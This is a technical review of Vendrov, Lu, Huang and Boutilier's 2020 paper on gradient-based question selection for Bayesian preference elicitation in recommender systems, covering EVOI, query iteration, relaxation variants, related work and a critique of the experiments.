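# Gradient-based optimization for Bayesian preference elicitation: the 2020 paper by Vendrov, Lu, Huang and Boutilier

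## Choosing the question that most improves a recommendation

*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu, Huang and Boutilier, 2020) presents a fast way for recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, to choose which question to ask a user. The method scores each question by how much its answer should improve the recommendation. To find a high-scoring question, it lets the items in the question take any values and raises the score by gradient ascent, taking many small steps, each in the direction of fastest improvement. It then replaces these hypothetical items with real ones. In simulations with a million books, the method took about one to three seconds to choose a question.

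Preference elicitation means asking users questions to learn what they want. Most large recommenders do little of it and infer tastes from clicks, purchases and ratings. Craig Boutilier, who wrote the 2020 paper with three Google Research colleagues, has long argued for asking. His 2018 keynote talk, *Toward User-Centric Recommender Systems*, described recommenders' personalization as still limited and listed preference elicitation among the techniques that could improve it. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, argued for elicitation on the grounds that recommenders have to reflect the interests of the people they act for, which matters more as they start to take actions for users instead of only suggesting things. But answering questions takes time and effort, so a system should ask few of them and choose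 them well.

### Items, tastes and answers

Vendrov and colleagues represent each of the N items in the catalogue as a list of d numbers, x. These can be plain attributes such as price or length, or an embedding, a list of numbers learned from data that places each item as a point in space. Each user has a utility vector u, also d numbers long. The user's utility for an item is the dot product x · u, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

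The system does not have u. It has a belief P, a probability distribution over the utility vectors the user might have, which usually starts from what earlier users liked. Because utility is linear, the expected utility of an item depends only on the average utility vector under the belief:

EU(x; P) = x · E[u]

The best recommendation is the item with the highest expected utility. Write V(P) for that highest value.

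A question consists of a query slate of k items, x₁ to xₖ, and the user says which one is best. With k = 2 it is a pairwise comparison. To learn from an answer the system needs a response model, the assumed probability R(xᵢ | q; u) that a user with utility vector u picks item xᵢ from slate q. Under the noiseless model the user always picks the item with the highest utility. Under the logistic model the user sometimes errs, and errs more often when the items are close:

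R(xᵢ | q; u) = exp(xᵢ · u / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ · u / τ)

The temperature τ sets how noisy the user's answers are, from almost always right when τ is near zero to close to random when it is very high. After the user gives an answer r, Bayes' rule produces the new belief Pᵣ by multiplying the old probability of each utility vector by the probability that a user with that vector would answer r, then rescaling.

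### The expected value of information

A good question is one whose answer leads to a better recommendation. The posterior expected utility (PEU) of a question is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer, averaged over the possible answers:

PEU(q; P) = Σᵣ R(r | q; P) V(Pᵣ)

where R(r | q; P) is the probability of answer r averaged over the belief. The expected value of information (EVOI) subtracts what the system could have achieved without asking:

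EVOI(q; P) = PEU(q; P) − V(P)

EVOI is never negative, since a system can always ignore an answer. The system should stop asking and make a recommendation once the best available question's EVOI is too low to justify bothering the user. EVOI is myopic, meaning it is calculated as if each question were the last.

For example, a catalogue might have three films, each scored for comedy and drama: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6). The user is equally likely to care only about comedy, u = (1, 0), or only about drama, u = (0, 1). A and B each have an expected utility of 0.5, and C has 0.6, so the system should recommend C if it asks no question.

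With noiseless answers, "A or B?" separates the two kinds of user. The system then recommends a film worth 1, so the EVOI is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. "A or C?" also has an EVOI of 0.4. A comedy lover picks A, while a drama lover, for whom A is worth nothing, picks C. From the answer C, the system can infer that B is the best recommendation, even though B was not in the question.

With noisy answers, the two questions no longer tie, and "A or B?" has the higher EVOI. At temperature 1, a comedy lover picks A over B with probability 0.731, and a drama lover picks B with the same probability. The system recommends whichever film the user picks, which gives an expected utility of 0.731 and an EVOI of about 0.131. In "A or C?", the films are closer in utility. The comedy lover prefers A by only 0.4 and picks it with probability 0.599, while the drama lover prefers C by 0.6 and picks it with probability 0.646.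 The system still recommends A after the answer A and B after the answer C, but its recommendation matches the user's taste only 62.2 per cent of the time. The EVOI is about 0.022, a sixth of the EVOI for "A or B?".

Many researchers instead choose questions by information gain, asking the one expected to reduce uncertainty about u the most. Canal and colleagues did this in 2019 for pairwise comparisons over embeddings. Information gain is often easier to compute, but a question can score well on it even if the answer changes no recommendation. Suppose each film has a third number, which is 0 for A, B and C, and each user's third number is equally likely to be +1 or −1, whatever their taste for comedy. Add two poor films, D = (0, 0, 0.1) and E = (0, 0, −0.1). With noiseless answers, "D or E?" yields one bit of information, exactly as much as "A or B?". But neither D nor E is ever worth more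 than 0.1, so the system recommends C whatever the user replies, and the EVOI is zero.

Another approach uses no probabilities. The system keeps the set of utility vectors that fit the answers so far and recommends the item whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the utility of the user's best item minus the utility of the recommended item. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues developed this minimax-regret approach for products with many possible configurations. In the three-film example, the system recommends C, whose regret is at most 0.4, against 1 for A or B. It would still recommend C if 95 per cent of users were comedy lovers, even though A would then have an expected utility of 0.95. However, the system needs no prior belief and can guarantee a limit on the loss. Viappiani and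 Boutilier see noise as the main weakness, because one mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the user's true utility vector.

### Earlier Bayesian work

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr kept a probability distribution over utility functions and asked the question with the highest myopic EVOI. They stopped asking once the expected loss from the recommendation fell below a set threshold.

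In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Boutilier objected to myopic question selection because a question can be worthless alone but valuable as the first of two. In his example, the user loves two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, but the system doesn't know which two. A seventh outcome is safe and worth about 0.75. Learning that the user loves one particular outcome leaves two candidate pairs, and choosing either is worth about 0.725, which is still less than the safe choice. No single answer changes the decision, so a myopic system asks nothing, although a few questions in a row would lead to a decision worth about 0.95. Boutilier therefore treated the whole conversation as one planning problem. With only four outcomes and six decisions, the main phase of computation took over three hours, though it could run before the user arrived. Most later work,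 including the 2020 paper, went back to myopic EVOI. However, Boutilier had already proposed using gradient ascent to tune the one continuous setting in some of his 2002 questions, the odds in a hypothetical gamble, which anticipated the 2020 method.

In 2003 Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, applied EVOI to film ratings, where the question is which film a user should rate next. On a dataset of 1,003 films, choosing by EVOI improved the recommendations clearly more than choosing at random, while choosing by entropy did no better than random. The entropy result is only limited evidence against information gain, because the method they tested picked the films whose ratings varied most across the whole population and ignored what the system had already learned about the individual. EVOI also required a lot of computation, because the system had to update its prediction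 for every film under each possible rating of each film it might ask about. They computed bounds in advance that ruled out most of these updates, and found that they could drop 60 per cent of the candidate questions with little loss.

Guo and Sanner returned to comparisons between items in 2010, using a simplified Gaussian belief. Their algorithms scored every pair of items in the catalogue, or, in a greedy version, a number of pairs proportional to the catalogue's size. Vendrov and colleagues judged neither approach practical for real-time use with millions of items.

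### Query iteration

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a way to improve a question without comparing it with all the others. Their method, query iteration, starts with any query slate. For each answer the user might give, it updates the belief and finds the real item with the highest expected utility, an operation that Vendrov and colleagues call deep retrieval. The resulting k items, one for each possible answer, form the recommendation slate. This becomes the next query slate, and the process repeats until the slate stops changing. With noiseless answers, no step can lower the EVOI.

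For the proof, let X be the original query slate and Y its recommendation slate, so that a user who picks xᵢ receives yᵢ. PEU(X) is then the average, over users, of the utility of the yᵢ they receive. If users could instead choose directly from Y, each would take their favourite yᵢ, which is at least as good for them as the one they receive after answering X. The average utility of letting users choose from Y is therefore at least PEU(X). PEU(Y) is at least as high as that average, because after a user answers a query about Y, the system can recommend the chosen item or something better. Hence PEU(Y) ≥ PEU(X), and since EVOI subtracts the same V(P) from both, EVOI(Y) ≥ EVOI(X).

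In the three-film example, the recommendation after "A or C?" is A if the user answers A, but B if the user answers C, so query iteration replaces the question with "A or B?". With noiseless answers, the replacement doesn't change the EVOI, which is 0.4 for both questions. At temperature 1, it raises the EVOI from 0.022 to 0.131.

If both places in the starting slate hold film C, the answer carries no information, the best item afterwards is still C, and the procedure is stuck at an EVOI of zero. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by starting from the current best recommendation and the favourite items of users drawn at random from the belief. When answers are noiseless, this guarantees a question with some value but doesn't guarantee the best one. They give no bound on the number of steps, but the slates settled quickly in their experiments.

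The same argument yields a more surprising result for systems that show several items at once and let the user take one. The selection value of a set is the average utility of the item users take from it. If answers are noiseless, the set of k items with the highest selection value is also the best question of that size, so the system doesn't have to trade safe choices that please the user against revealing ones that teach it something. To see why, let M be that set and let X be any question with k items. The recommendation slate of X has a selection value of at least PEU(X), M has a selection value at least as high as that slate's, and PEU(M) is at least the selection value of M. Therefore PEU(M) is at least PEU(X). Viappiani and Boutilier's 2011 summary is titled *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries: There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!*

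A best question is not always a best set to recommend. "A or C?" is a best question in the noiseless three-film example, but as a set to choose from it is worth only 0.8, against 1 for A and B. The best set also does not always consist of the best single items. In Viappiani and Boutilier's laptop example, half of the users care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. Two middling laptops have the highest individual expected utility, 0.55 each, but offering that pair is worth 0.6, while offering the two extreme laptops is worth 1. A middling laptop is a good compromise when the system must pick one without knowing what the user cares about, but a user offered both extremes can choose the one that suits them.

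Finding a good set to offer is also easier than finding a good question, because the system does not have to search for a new best item after every answer. With noiseless answers, each added item contributes less the more items the set already holds. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the most useful remaining item, therefore reaches at least 75 per cent of the best possible value for pairs and at least 63 per cent for sets of any size. The proof for query iteration also holds when the items in X do not exist, and the 2020 paper relies on this. Any question about imaginary items can therefore be replaced with an equally good or better question about real items only.

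Logistic noise weakens these results by a limited amount. Suppose a user values one item in a pair z more than the other. The user picks the worse item with probability 1 / (1 + exp(z/τ)), and loses z by doing so. This probability falls fast enough as z grows that the expected loss never exceeds about 0.279τ for a pair. For a set of three, the maximum is about 0.463τ. Viappiani and Boutilier show that replacing a query slate with its recommendation slate lowers the EVOI by at most the maximum loss for that slate size. They also show that the best set to recommend, when used as a question, has an EVOI within the same amount of the best question's.

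The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the temperature. At τ = 0.1 the possible loss for a pair is 0.028, which is small compared with the 0.4 at stake in the three-film example. At τ = 1 it is 0.279, which is more than the EVOI of "A or B?", so the guarantee is uninformative. Actual losses can be far below the bound. In a five-item example at temperature 1, asking about the best pair to offer had an EVOI only 0.015 below that of the best question. But the best question's EVOI was just 0.020, so a system that relied on the equivalence would have got a quarter of the available benefit.

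### The cost of searching a large catalogue

Beliefs over utility vectors rarely allow exact calculation, so Vendrov and colleagues, like Viappiani and Boutilier before them, draw m sampled users, u₁ to uₘ, from the belief and average over them:

PEU(q) ≈ Σᵢ maxᵧ (1/m) Σⱼ (y · uⱼ) R(xᵢ | q; uⱼ)

Here i runs over the k possible answers, j over the sampled users, and the maximum over every item y in the catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues estimate that scoring one question takes on the order of N·m·k² steps, where N is the number of items, m is the number of sampled users, and the second factor of k comes from the k terms in each response probability. A catalogue of N items has N-choose-k possible slates. With a million items, 100 sampled users and pairwise comparisons, there are about 500 billion questions, and scoring each one takes about 400 million steps. A machine that performed a trillion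 steps a second would need about six years to choose one question.

When utility is linear, the system can average the sampled users once for each answer and then take one dot product per item. As Viappiani and Boutilier note, this reduces the computation for scoring a question to roughly N·k. The same machine would then need about twelve days. The number of possible questions is the larger obstacle, and query iteration removes it by examining only a handful of slates. But each step still has to find the best item after each of the k answers, which generally means going through the whole catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues set out to avoid those repeated scans by letting the items vary continuously during the search.

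## Replacing the search through the catalogue with gradient ascent

The PEU of a question depends on the k items in the query slate and the k items in the recommendation slate, one for each answer. Query iteration takes all of these items from the catalogue. Vendrov and colleagues instead use a continuous relaxation, in which an item can be any list of d numbers, whether or not a real item has those numbers. Gradient ascent then chooses a question by adjusting 2kd numbers, however large the catalogue is. For a pairwise comparison of items with 50 numbers each, that is 200 numbers. A final step replaces the invented items with real ones.

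### The relaxed objective

The system draws m sampled users from its belief and stacks their utility vectors as the rows of a matrix U. The columns of a second matrix, X, are the items in the query slate, and the columns of a third, Y, are the items in the recommendation slate. The product UX holds each sampled user's utility for each item in the question. The softmax function, which is the logistic response model applied to a whole row at once, turns each row into that user's probabilities of giving each answer. The product UY holds the utility each user would get from each recommendation. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry (written ∘), adding up the entries and dividing by m gives the average utility the sampled users end up with:

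F(X, Y) = (1/m) × the sum of all entries of [UY ∘ softmax(UX / τ)]

When Y contains the best real item for each answer, F is the PEU of question X, as estimated from the sampled users.

The gradient shows how the search moves each item. Write pᵢⱼ for the probability that user j gives answer i, and vⱼ for the utility user j gets on average over the answers they might give. Then:

gradient for yᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ uⱼ

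gradient for xᵢ = (1/(mτ)) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (yᵢ · uⱼ − vⱼ) uⱼ

Each recommendation moves towards the tastes of the users likely to receive it. Each item in the question moves towards the tastes of users who would gain from the matching recommendation, and away from those of users who would lose by it. Vendrov and colleagues use Adam for these steps, a standard method that adapts the step size separately for each number being optimized.

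The calculation has the form of a small neural network whose input is a utility vector. One layer, with weights X and a softmax, produces the answer probabilities, while a parallel layer, with weights Y, produces the utilities of the recommendations. The output is the sum of each probability multiplied by the corresponding utility. The sampled users serve as training examples, and the weights adjusted in training are the items themselves. Standard software such as TensorFlow or PyTorch can therefore compute the gradients and spread the work over parallel hardware. With 100 sampled users, 50 numbers per item and two items per slate, the two matrix products in a step take 20,000 multiplications. Finding the best of a million such items after each of two answers takes 100 million.

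Learned embeddings suit this method because its basic form assumes that utility is linear in the numbers that describe an item. Many models that learn embeddings from ratings already assume this, since they fit item and user vectors whose dot products predict the ratings. Linearity is a stronger assumption for plain attributes, because a buyer may want a car that is neither too small nor too large. Vendrov and colleagues note that their method can also be extended to non-linear utilities. Embeddings also vary continuously, so the search can take small steps through them, which it can't do with an attribute like the number of doors on a car.

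### Returning to real items

The search produces invented items, but the system must ask about real ones. Vendrov and colleagues warn that replacing each invented item with its nearest neighbour in the catalogue can ruin the question, because the nearest real items may differ only in ways that reveal nothing useful. In the three-film example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6), suppose the search has produced P = (0.7, 0.5) and Q = (0.5, 0.7). With noiseless answers, comedy lovers pick P and drama lovers pick Q, so the answer determines which film to recommend. But C is the nearest real film to both P and Q, so after the replacement the question would compare C with itself.

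Vendrov and colleagues instead use a single deep retrieval and make the question from the items it finds. If the best film is A after the answer P and B after the answer Q, the system asks the user "A or B?". By Viappiani and Boutilier's 2010 theorem, replacing P and Q with A and B cannot lower the EVOI when answers are noiseless, and can lower it only by a limited amount under logistic noise. If two answers lead to the same film, the system replaces the duplicate with the next best film for that answer.

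The theorem does not guarantee that the invented question is good. It compares the two questions by the real recommendations that follow them, but a search that can also invent the recommendations may have been improving something else. Suppose that each user also has a third taste, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that A, B and C all score zero on it. If answers are almost noiseless and items can have any length up to 1, the highest value of F is 1.22, from a pair that differs only in the third number, about (0.41, 0.41, 0.82) and (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). The best pair that separates comedy lovers from drama lovers has a value of only 1. Yet the best real film is C after either answer, because every real film scores zero on the third taste. The rule for duplicates then replaces one C with A or B, which happens to make a good question that the gradient search did nothing to find.

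### Questions about items that do not exist

Viappiani and Boutilier conclude from the same result that asking about an unavailable item is pointless when answers are noiseless. They see this as useful in practice because behavioural decision scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical items. A search through invented items is consistent with this conclusion, since those items are only intermediate steps in the computation and users never see them.

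With logistic noise, a question about invented items can be better than any question about real ones. At temperature 1, "A or B?" has an EVOI of 0.131. If the system could ask about (10, 0) and (0, 10), which are ten times as strong in comedy or drama, almost every user would pick the right one and the EVOI would be nearly 0.4. The difference, 0.269, is almost as large as the theorem's limit of 0.279. Without a limit on the length of the item vectors, the search could also raise its score just by making them longer, because the simulated users would then make fewer mistakes.

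### Four versions of the search

Vendrov and colleagues describe four versions, all of which finish with one deep retrieval. The versions differ mainly in how they choose the recommendations during the search.

| Version | Recommendations during the search | Scans of the catalogue before the final retrieval | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContFree | The same invented items as in the question | None | Drifting far from any real item |
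| ContReg | The same invented items, with a penalty for distance from real ones | One per gradient step | Staying near the starting items |
| ContDeepRetr | The best real items, updated at every step | One per gradient step | Too slow for a large catalogue |
| ContAlter | The best real items, updated periodically | One per round of steps | Fitting the question to outdated recommendations |

ContFree and ContReg set X = Y. The 2010 theorem supports this shortcut because, with noiseless answers, some optimal question is always its own recommendation slate, and with logistic noise this is approximately true. F then equals the slate's selection value, which for real items never exceeds the PEU.

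ContFree doesn't use the catalogue until the end, so it is the fastest version, but also the one that would go wrong on the third taste. ContReg keeps the search closer to real items by subtracting a penalty, which is the squared distance from each invented item to its nearest real neighbour, multiplied by a strength λ. However, finding that neighbour generally means going through the catalogue at every step. The penalty can also trap the search near one real item, since reaching another means crossing the empty space between them.

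ContDeepRetr relaxes only the question and always recommends real items, so the third taste would not distort its results. Vendrov and colleagues suggest that this version needs no limit on length, because real items score higher and the search will move towards them. The pair (10, 0) and (0, 10) is a counterexample, because stretching A and B further always raises the score. This may do little harm, since deep retrieval still returns A and B, but the score overstates how good the real question will be.

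ContAlter keeps the recommendations fixed while gradient steps improve the question, then looks up the best recommendations again and repeats. Query iteration also looks up recommendations once per round, so ContAlter does not necessarily scan the catalogue less often. Query iteration uses the recommendations directly as the next question, while ContAlter first fits an invented question to them. ContAlter also stalls if the recommendations are all the same, because then no answer is better for the user than any other and the gradient with respect to the question is zero. Vendrov and colleagues prevent this in their text by replacing duplicates at every lookup, but in their pseudocode they replace them only at the end.

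### The three-film example

Suppose ContFree starts from "A or C?" at temperature 1, with a maximum item length of 1. The first gradient is (0.35, 0.11) for A and (0.15, 0.39) for C. C moves towards drama about two and a half times as fast as towards comedy, mainly because drama lovers are more likely to pick C.

Among mirrored pairs, (a, b) and (b, a), the best is about (0.99, 0.13) and (0.13, 0.99), with a value of 0.736, compared with 0.731 for A and B. The invented pair does slightly better because about 30 per cent of users pick the wrong item, and a little drama in the comedy item reduces the value lost when they do. Deep retrieval then returns A and B, the best question in the catalogue.

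### Where the search starts

The problem is non-convex, so F can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. The starting point can also keep the two items identical. If both start at C, they have the same gradient, (0.25, 0.25), and move together to (0.71, 0.71). Deep retrieval finds C after both answers and replaces one copy with A or B. The resulting question has an EVOI of 0.022, compared with 0.131 for "A or B?". At temperature 1, even a tiny difference between the starting items would have separated them.

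Vendrov and colleagues therefore run the search from several starting points, ten in most of their tests. They compare three ways of choosing them:

- **Random** starts from random vectors.
- **RandUserTopItem** draws k sampled users and starts from each one's favourite real item, much as Viappiani and Boutilier did for query iteration.
- **Balanced** starts from a question, possibly about invented items, that divides the sampled users into k groups of about equal size, each giving a different answer.

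In the three-film example, RandUserTopItem starts from A and B if it draws one user of each kind. Half the time it draws two of the same kind and starts from two identical items. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by drawing again until the new user strictly prefers their own favourite to the items already chosen. Restarts also help, because the chance of drawing two users of the same kind ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. Even a balanced start may not be useful, since a question about the third taste would also divide the users in half.

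### The same objective in Bayesian optimization

The idea behind X = Y also appears in Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best design or setting when each trial is expensive. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, study experiments with several results, such as different measures of a vehicle's safety. To learn how a decision-maker weighs these results, the system asks them to compare pairs of outcomes. It models their utility g with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, so utility need not be linear. The system chooses the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

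EUBO(y₁, y₂) = E[max{g(y₁), g(y₂)}]

This is the selection value for someone who never makes a mistake. ContFree's objective is the same quantity with mistakes included.

Lin and colleagues prove that Viappiani and Boutilier's equivalence carries over: with noiseless answers, any pair that maximises EUBO is also a best question. They use a different noise model from the logistic one, with noise level λ, and show that the EVOI of the chosen pair is at most about 0.43λ below that of the best noiseless question. EUBO also has a simple formula. If Δ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of g(y₁) − g(y₂), and μ₂ is the mean of g(y₂), then

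EUBO = μ₂ + Δ Φ(Δ/σ) + σ φ(Δ/σ)

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution.

Unlike Vendrov and colleagues, Lin and colleagues allow questions about hypothetical outcomes, because producing real ones would require more experiments, which are slow. When the search could use any outcomes within a wide range, it used too many questions on outcomes that no design could achieve, which is also a risk for ContFree. The search did better in their simulations when they limited it to outcomes that seemed achievable given the experiments so far.

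In *qEUBO*, Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extend the criterion to questions with more than two options. For logistic noise, they obtain the same limits on the loss as Viappiani and Boutilier. They also prove that, for pairwise questions over a finite set of options and under some technical conditions, the expected regret falls to zero faster than 1/n as the number of questions n grows. The proof assumes that the system finds the highest-scoring question each time, which ContFree's gradient search cannot guarantee.

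Not every reasonable-looking criterion has this guarantee. Astudillo and colleagues show that batch expected improvement, a popular alternative, can fail permanently when the exact value of the current best option is already known. The questions it selects then never include that option, so the answers never show whether another option is better.

Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, show that for pairwise comparisons the system can calculate EVOI itself instead of using EUBO as a substitute. "Knowledge gradient" is the name for myopic EVOI in Bayesian optimization. They assume a Gaussian process model and set the noise level to 1. If the user prefers x₁ to x₂, the expected utility of any option x changes from μ(x) to

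μ(x) + [φ(t) / Φ(t)] × Cov[f(x), f(x₁) − f(x₂)] / s

where f is the utility function, s² is the variance of f(x₁) − f(x₂) plus 1, and t is the mean of that difference divided by s. An option's expected utility therefore rises if its utility tends to be high when x₁ is much better than x₂.

Wu and Gardner then optimize four points together: the two options in the question and one recommendation for each answer. This has the same structure as F(X, Y) with X and Y separate. Because every point in their search space is a real option, they keep the question and discard the recommendations. Vendrov and colleagues instead discard the invented question and build a real one from the recommendations.

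None of these three papers cites the 2020 paper. Lin and colleagues and Astudillo and colleagues both build on Viappiani and Boutilier's 2010 proof, and Wu and Gardner build on their work. The similarities therefore come from a shared source and do not show that the 2020 paper influenced them.

Wu and Gardner's results also show that the shortcut, EUBO, tends to select two options that are both close to the current best estimate, and comparing them reveals little when answers are noisy. With low noise, the exact method outperformed EUBO and the other alternatives on five of six test functions. EUBO did slightly better in a separate test with error-free answers, because the exact method's model still included noise, which made its choices too cautious.

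ContFree's objective can fail in a similar way. In the three-film example, when the temperature is above about 1.41, the best mirror-image pair is two copies of (0.71, 0.71), so the answer carries no information. At temperature 2, deep retrieval and the rule for duplicates turn this pair into "A or C?" or "B or C?". Both have an EVOI of zero, while "A or B?" still has an EVOI of 0.022.

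## How the method performed, and what its tests assume

Vendrov and colleagues used simulated users to test questions about whole items in three catalogues: artificial items, films and books. In each trial, they drew a utility vector to represent the user's true preferences and hid it from the system, which had only its belief about the vector. The system asked ten questions, and the simulated user answered by the logistic model. After each answer, the researchers calculated the regret of the item the system would then recommend.

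The tests compared the gradient methods with query iteration and some simpler methods. Exhaustive search scores every possible question. The greedy method builds the slate one item at a time, by selection value. RandUserTopItem, one of the starting points for the gradient search, can also be used alone, in which case the system asks about the sampled users' favourite items without calculating EVOI.

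### How good the questions were

In the artificial catalogue, each item and each user was a list of ten random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Each of the 20 trials had 5,000 items and 100 sampled users. The average regret was 10.45 without any questions. ContAlter, which alternates gradient steps with lookups of the best real items, brought it down to 1.0 in five questions, and the other gradient versions did about as well. Query iteration, the greedy method and RandUserTopItem each needed seven questions to do the same.

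ContAlter's advantage did not come from the first question. The average EVOI of that question was 3.361 for exhaustive search, 3.325 for query iteration, 3.269 for RandUserTopItem, 3.266 for ContAlter, 3.161 for ContFree and 3.078 for the greedy method. Even the greedy method got 92 per cent of the best possible value, so the methods had little room to differ. After the first question, EVOI is not comparable across methods because different questions lead to different beliefs. The evidence for ContAlter here is therefore its lower regret, averaged over only 20 trials.

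The film test ran 100 trials on MovieLens-100K, a set of ratings covering 1,682 films, using embeddings of ten numbers. Regret started slightly below 0.3. RandUserTopItem reduced it to 0.03 in five questions, while ContAlter, query iteration, the greedy method and exhaustive search all took six. ContAlter took six even though it chose a better first question than most of the other methods, with an EVOI of 0.083 against a best value of 0.084. Query iteration, the greedy method and RandUserTopItem reached 0.0725 at most.

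Vendrov and colleagues attribute the 0.084, probably by mistake, to a search restricted to the five films with the highest expected utility. A search of all pairs includes the ten pairs those five films can form, so it can't do worse under the same conditions. They also call the winning method intractable, which fits a search of all pairs but not a comparison of ten.

With five films per question, most methods needed only three or four questions to reach the same regret. The greedy method's first question had the highest EVOI, 0.167, and ContAlter's had 0.157. The restricted search now had only one possible question, the top five films. Its EVOI was 0.134, lower than every other method's in all 100 trials. This fits the earlier point that the best individual items often make a poor set.

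The largest test used Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Each of the 100 trials had 100 sampled users and 200,000 books with 50-dimensional embeddings. The gradient search did worse on this test. With the Balanced start, which begins with a question that splits the sampled users evenly, ContAlter took five questions to reach a regret of 0.1 and fell behind the leading methods. The first question's EVOI was about 0.076 for the gradient methods and 0.089 for the others. Vendrov and colleagues suspect that real books cluster in ways the Balanced start does not account for, so the search stops at a poor local maximum.

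The gradient methods became competitive on Goodreads when they started from RandUserTopItem. But RandUserTopItem was competitive on its own, so it is unclear how much the gradient steps added.

The noise settings may also have hurt the search. On Goodreads, the search used a temperature of 0.02, while the evaluation used 0.1. If two books differ in utility by 0.1, users pick the worse one 0.7 per cent of the time at the lower temperature and 27 per cent of the time at the higher one. If the evaluation temperature also governed the simulated answers, as seems likely, the questions were optimized for much more reliable users than the ones who answered them. The artificial catalogue had the same mismatch, but utilities there typically differed by several units, so mistakes were rare at either temperature.

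Noise also weakens the guarantee for going back to real items. For a pair, the loss is at most 0.279τ. That limit is less than 1 per cent of the first question's EVOI in the artificial catalogue and about 3 per cent for films, but nearly a third for books.

### Speed

Vendrov and colleagues timed three methods on a workstation with a 12-core processor. The table gives the average number of seconds each took to choose a question.

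| Catalogue | Sampled users | Items per question | Greedy | ContAlter | ContFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films | 943 | 2 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| 200,000 books | 100 | 2 | 0.14 | 2.24 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 books | 100 | 2 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 books | 500 | 5 | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

ContFree takes about as long for a million books as for 1,682 films, because it uses the catalogue only once, at the end. The greedy method calculates how much each sampled user would like each item, so its time grows with the number of sampled users and the number of items. Exhaustive search took more than a day even for the films.

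The gradient methods are faster only on the largest problems. When choosing pairs from a million books with 100 sampled users, the greedy method was slightly faster than ContFree and about three times as fast as ContAlter. With 500 sampled users, ContFree was faster, taking 0.94 seconds against the greedy method's 4.26. But the quality tests on artificial items and books used only 100 sampled users, and the paper doesn't show that 500 produce better questions. With 200,000 books, the size of the Goodreads quality test, the greedy method took 0.14 seconds and ContAlter took 2.24.

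The timing tests also used the Balanced start, which gave the weaker results on Goodreads. Starting from RandUserTopItem would add the time needed to find the sampled users' favourite books.

Vendrov and colleagues left out the other methods because, they said, those with competitive EVOI do not scale. That is hard to accept for RandUserTopItem, which should be faster than ContFree. To choose a pair, RandUserTopItem finds two users' favourite items, which is about as much work as ContFree's final lookup, and ContFree also has to run the gradient search. On films, RandUserTopItem matched or beat the gradient methods.

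Vendrov and colleagues claim "state-of-the-art performance across several domains" in their abstract, but only "in some domains" in their conclusion, which fits the results better. ContAlter led on the artificial items, tied with several methods on films, and needed a starting point from a competing method to perform comparably on books. The paper shows that a question can be found in about a second without repeated passes through a million items, but it doesn't compare the quality of the questions on item sets large enough for this to save time.

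A later test gives the gradient approach somewhat more support. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and asked users to choose among five items, then comment on an attribute they chose. A gradient search ranked the items 10 to 15 per cent better than a greedy method or Thompson sampling, which fills the slate with the favourites of randomly drawn users, much like RandUserTopItem. But scoring a batch of random questions and keeping the best one gave a similar gain. Biyik and colleagues suggest that their simulated environment was simple enough for random slates to work well. They also replaced the optimized items with the nearest real ones, the shortcut that the 2020 paper warns against, so their test did not directly evaluate the earlier method.

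### Users who fit the model

A simulated user in these tests always answers, knows every item and makes mistakes only in the way the logistic model predicts. In the artificial catalogue, at the evaluation temperature of 0.1, a user comparing two random items would pick the worse one only about 1 per cent of the time.

The model also treats each mistake as independent, so a few more questions will correct it. But a real person who misremembers a film may make the same mistake every time the film comes up.

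Few readers could compare two books picked from 200,000. Vendrov and colleagues acknowledge this problem for films and note that the system could offer a "none of the above" answer. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used gradient-based EVOI to generate film conversations in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*. They kept only 2,109 popular films out of 62,000, because people can usually give useful answers only about films they know. Their simulated users still followed the logistic model and had linear utilities.

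Data from real people suggest that these simulations are optimistic. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found that MovieLens members ignored 98.8 per cent of prompts asking how they would rate a film. When members did answer, their guesses ordered pairs of unseen films the same way as their later ratings 72 per cent of the time.

Vendrov and colleagues also drew the true users in their simulations from the system's own prior, so the prior was always correct. The film test may have been even easier, because MovieLens-100K has 943 users and the system used 943 sampled users, which may have included the true user's own vector.

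A real new user may resemble none of the sampled users. When answers are reliable, a good pairwise question rules out about half of the sampled users, so only about one of 100 would remain after seven questions unless the system drew new ones. Biyik and colleagues found that repeatedly drawing new samples as the belief changed worked better than drawing one large batch, especially when the initial belief was far from the truth.

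### Linear utility

The tests define a user's true utility as a dot product, so they can't show what happens when real tastes are not linear. In the three-film example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6), someone might love pure comedy and pure drama equally but dislike mixtures of the two. Any utility vector that gives A and B the same positive utility gives C 20 per cent more, so the system would recommend C, the only film this person dislikes.

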